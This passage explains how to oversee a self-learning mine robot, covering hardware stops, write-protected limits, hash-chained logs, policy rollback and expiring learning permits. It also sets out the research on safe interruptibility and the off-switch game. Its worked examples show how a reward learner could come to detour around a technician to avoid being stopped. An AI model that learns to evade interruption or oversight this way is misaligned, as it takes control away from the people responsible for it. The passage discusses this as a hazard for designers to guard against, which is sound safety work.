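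Freezing therefore seems the better default where people may come near the robot. The owner of a robot working in an empty tunnel could reasonably allow more learning, because a failure there would mostly damage the robot.

### Oversight that works underground

The Machinery Regulation generally requires an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. For a learning robot, the stop should cut motor power through a circuit that no software can override. A legged robot may collapse when it loses power, so the circuit could give it one second to lower its body and then cut the power regardless. Only someone within reach can press a stop button. A switch on the tunnel gate could stop the robot before anyone enters, but it would need a cable or a local radio signal to the robot. A watchdog timer could cut the power if the main computer crashed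 and stopped sending regular signals, but it would not detect a bad policy running on a working computer.

Designers can store the maximum speed, motor current and permitted area on a separate chip that the learning software can't write to. This stops the robot from loosening a limit to raise its reward. However, any mistake the designers made, such as a braking figure that is too high for a wet floor, also stays in place until someone corrects it.

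**Tamper-evident logs.** A robot can link its records with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data and that changes if the data changes:

code for record *n* = hash(code for record *n* − 1, record *n*)

If someone alters record 500, its code and every later code stop matching. An intruder who controls the computer could recalculate them all, so the technician should take away a copy of the latest code after each visit. Between visits, a separate chip could sign the codes with a key that the main computer can't read.

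The log should identify the policy in use at each moment, and the robot should keep a copy of every version. The Machinery Regulation requires evidence of changes to installed software and a five-year log of uploaded safety software versions. It is unclear whether these duties cover weights that the robot changes by itself. A small actor network like CogRun's takes up about 0.7 megabytes, so daily copies for five years would fill about 1.3 gigabytes. For a model as large as π0.5, stored at two bytes per weight, daily copies over the same period would fill about 13 terabytes.

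Restoring an earlier policy undoes a bad update only if the robot also restores the critic and the stored experience from that time. Otherwise it may learn the same mistake again from the same records. Any physical damage also remains after the software is restored. If a bad gait has cracked a knee, the robot may fall sooner with the policy it was delivered with than with the bad gait. The robot should therefore test a restored policy at low speed near its dock, with a simpler backup controller ready.

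During an inspection visit, a technician can measure the robot's joints, clean its cameras, run tests that the learner has never seen and compare the stored versions. A hidden fault can last as long as the interval between visits. If visits are six months apart, a fault that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for three months on average, or about 270 trips for a robot that makes three a day.

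The designers could give the robot permission to learn for a limited number of days, walking hours and updates. A technician would renew the permission with a signed file at each visit. If the permission expired before a technician came, the robot would stop changing its policy and return to the last version that passed an inspection, provided that version still worked on the worn body. None of the rules above specifically requires such limits on learning. As with the other fixed limits, the learning software must not be able to change the clock and counters that enforce them.

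### Whether the robot learns to avoid being stopped

A robot that learns from reward might learn to avoid whatever interrupts it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied when this happens. They call a learner safely interruptible if being interrupted doesn't prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

The answer depends partly on how the learner calculates the target for its predictions. Two standard methods are Q-learning and Sarsa:

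Q-learning target = reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose a technician works beside the mine robot's usual route and presses stop on half its trips. Continuing past the technician is worth 10 points, stopping is worth 2, and a detour is worth 8. If we ignore discounting and immediate rewards, Sarsa values the usual route at 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the robot learns to take the detour and avoid the technician. Q-learning values the usual route at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action even when someone forced a different one, so the robot keeps to that route.

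Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible. Their proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a learner that keeps trying every action in every situation, and interruptions that leave enough uninterrupted experience. A neural network controlling a robot in a tunnel doesn't meet these conditions exactly, so the proof can guide the robot's design but doesn't guarantee that it will be safely interruptible.

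The reward function can also undo the benefit. CogRun is penalized while its backup controller is in charge, which usefully teaches it to avoid danger. If the designers applied the same penalty when a person pressed stop, even a Q-learning robot could learn to avoid people. The robot should also record that it stood still, not the action its policy had proposed, or the critic will attribute the stop to that action.

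*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines when a robot would have a positive reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Its objective is to achieve what the person wants, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to allow or block the action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person always makes the right choice, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting remains the best option as long as the person makes the wrong choice less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is certain that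 the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting at once.

The model also assumes that a person is present and that waiting carries no penalty. With a 5-point penalty, waiting for the September visit would be worth only 1, and the robot would act at once. The model doesn't apply to a controller like CogRun, which maximises a fixed reward and doesn't account for uncertainty about whether that reward is what people want.

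Designers therefore shouldn't rely on the robot's incentives to keep the stop button working. A separate circuit can cut the power whatever the policy has learned, but it can't prevent the robot from learning to avoid the person who would press it. Inspectors can look for this by checking the logs for route changes when a technician is in the tunnel.
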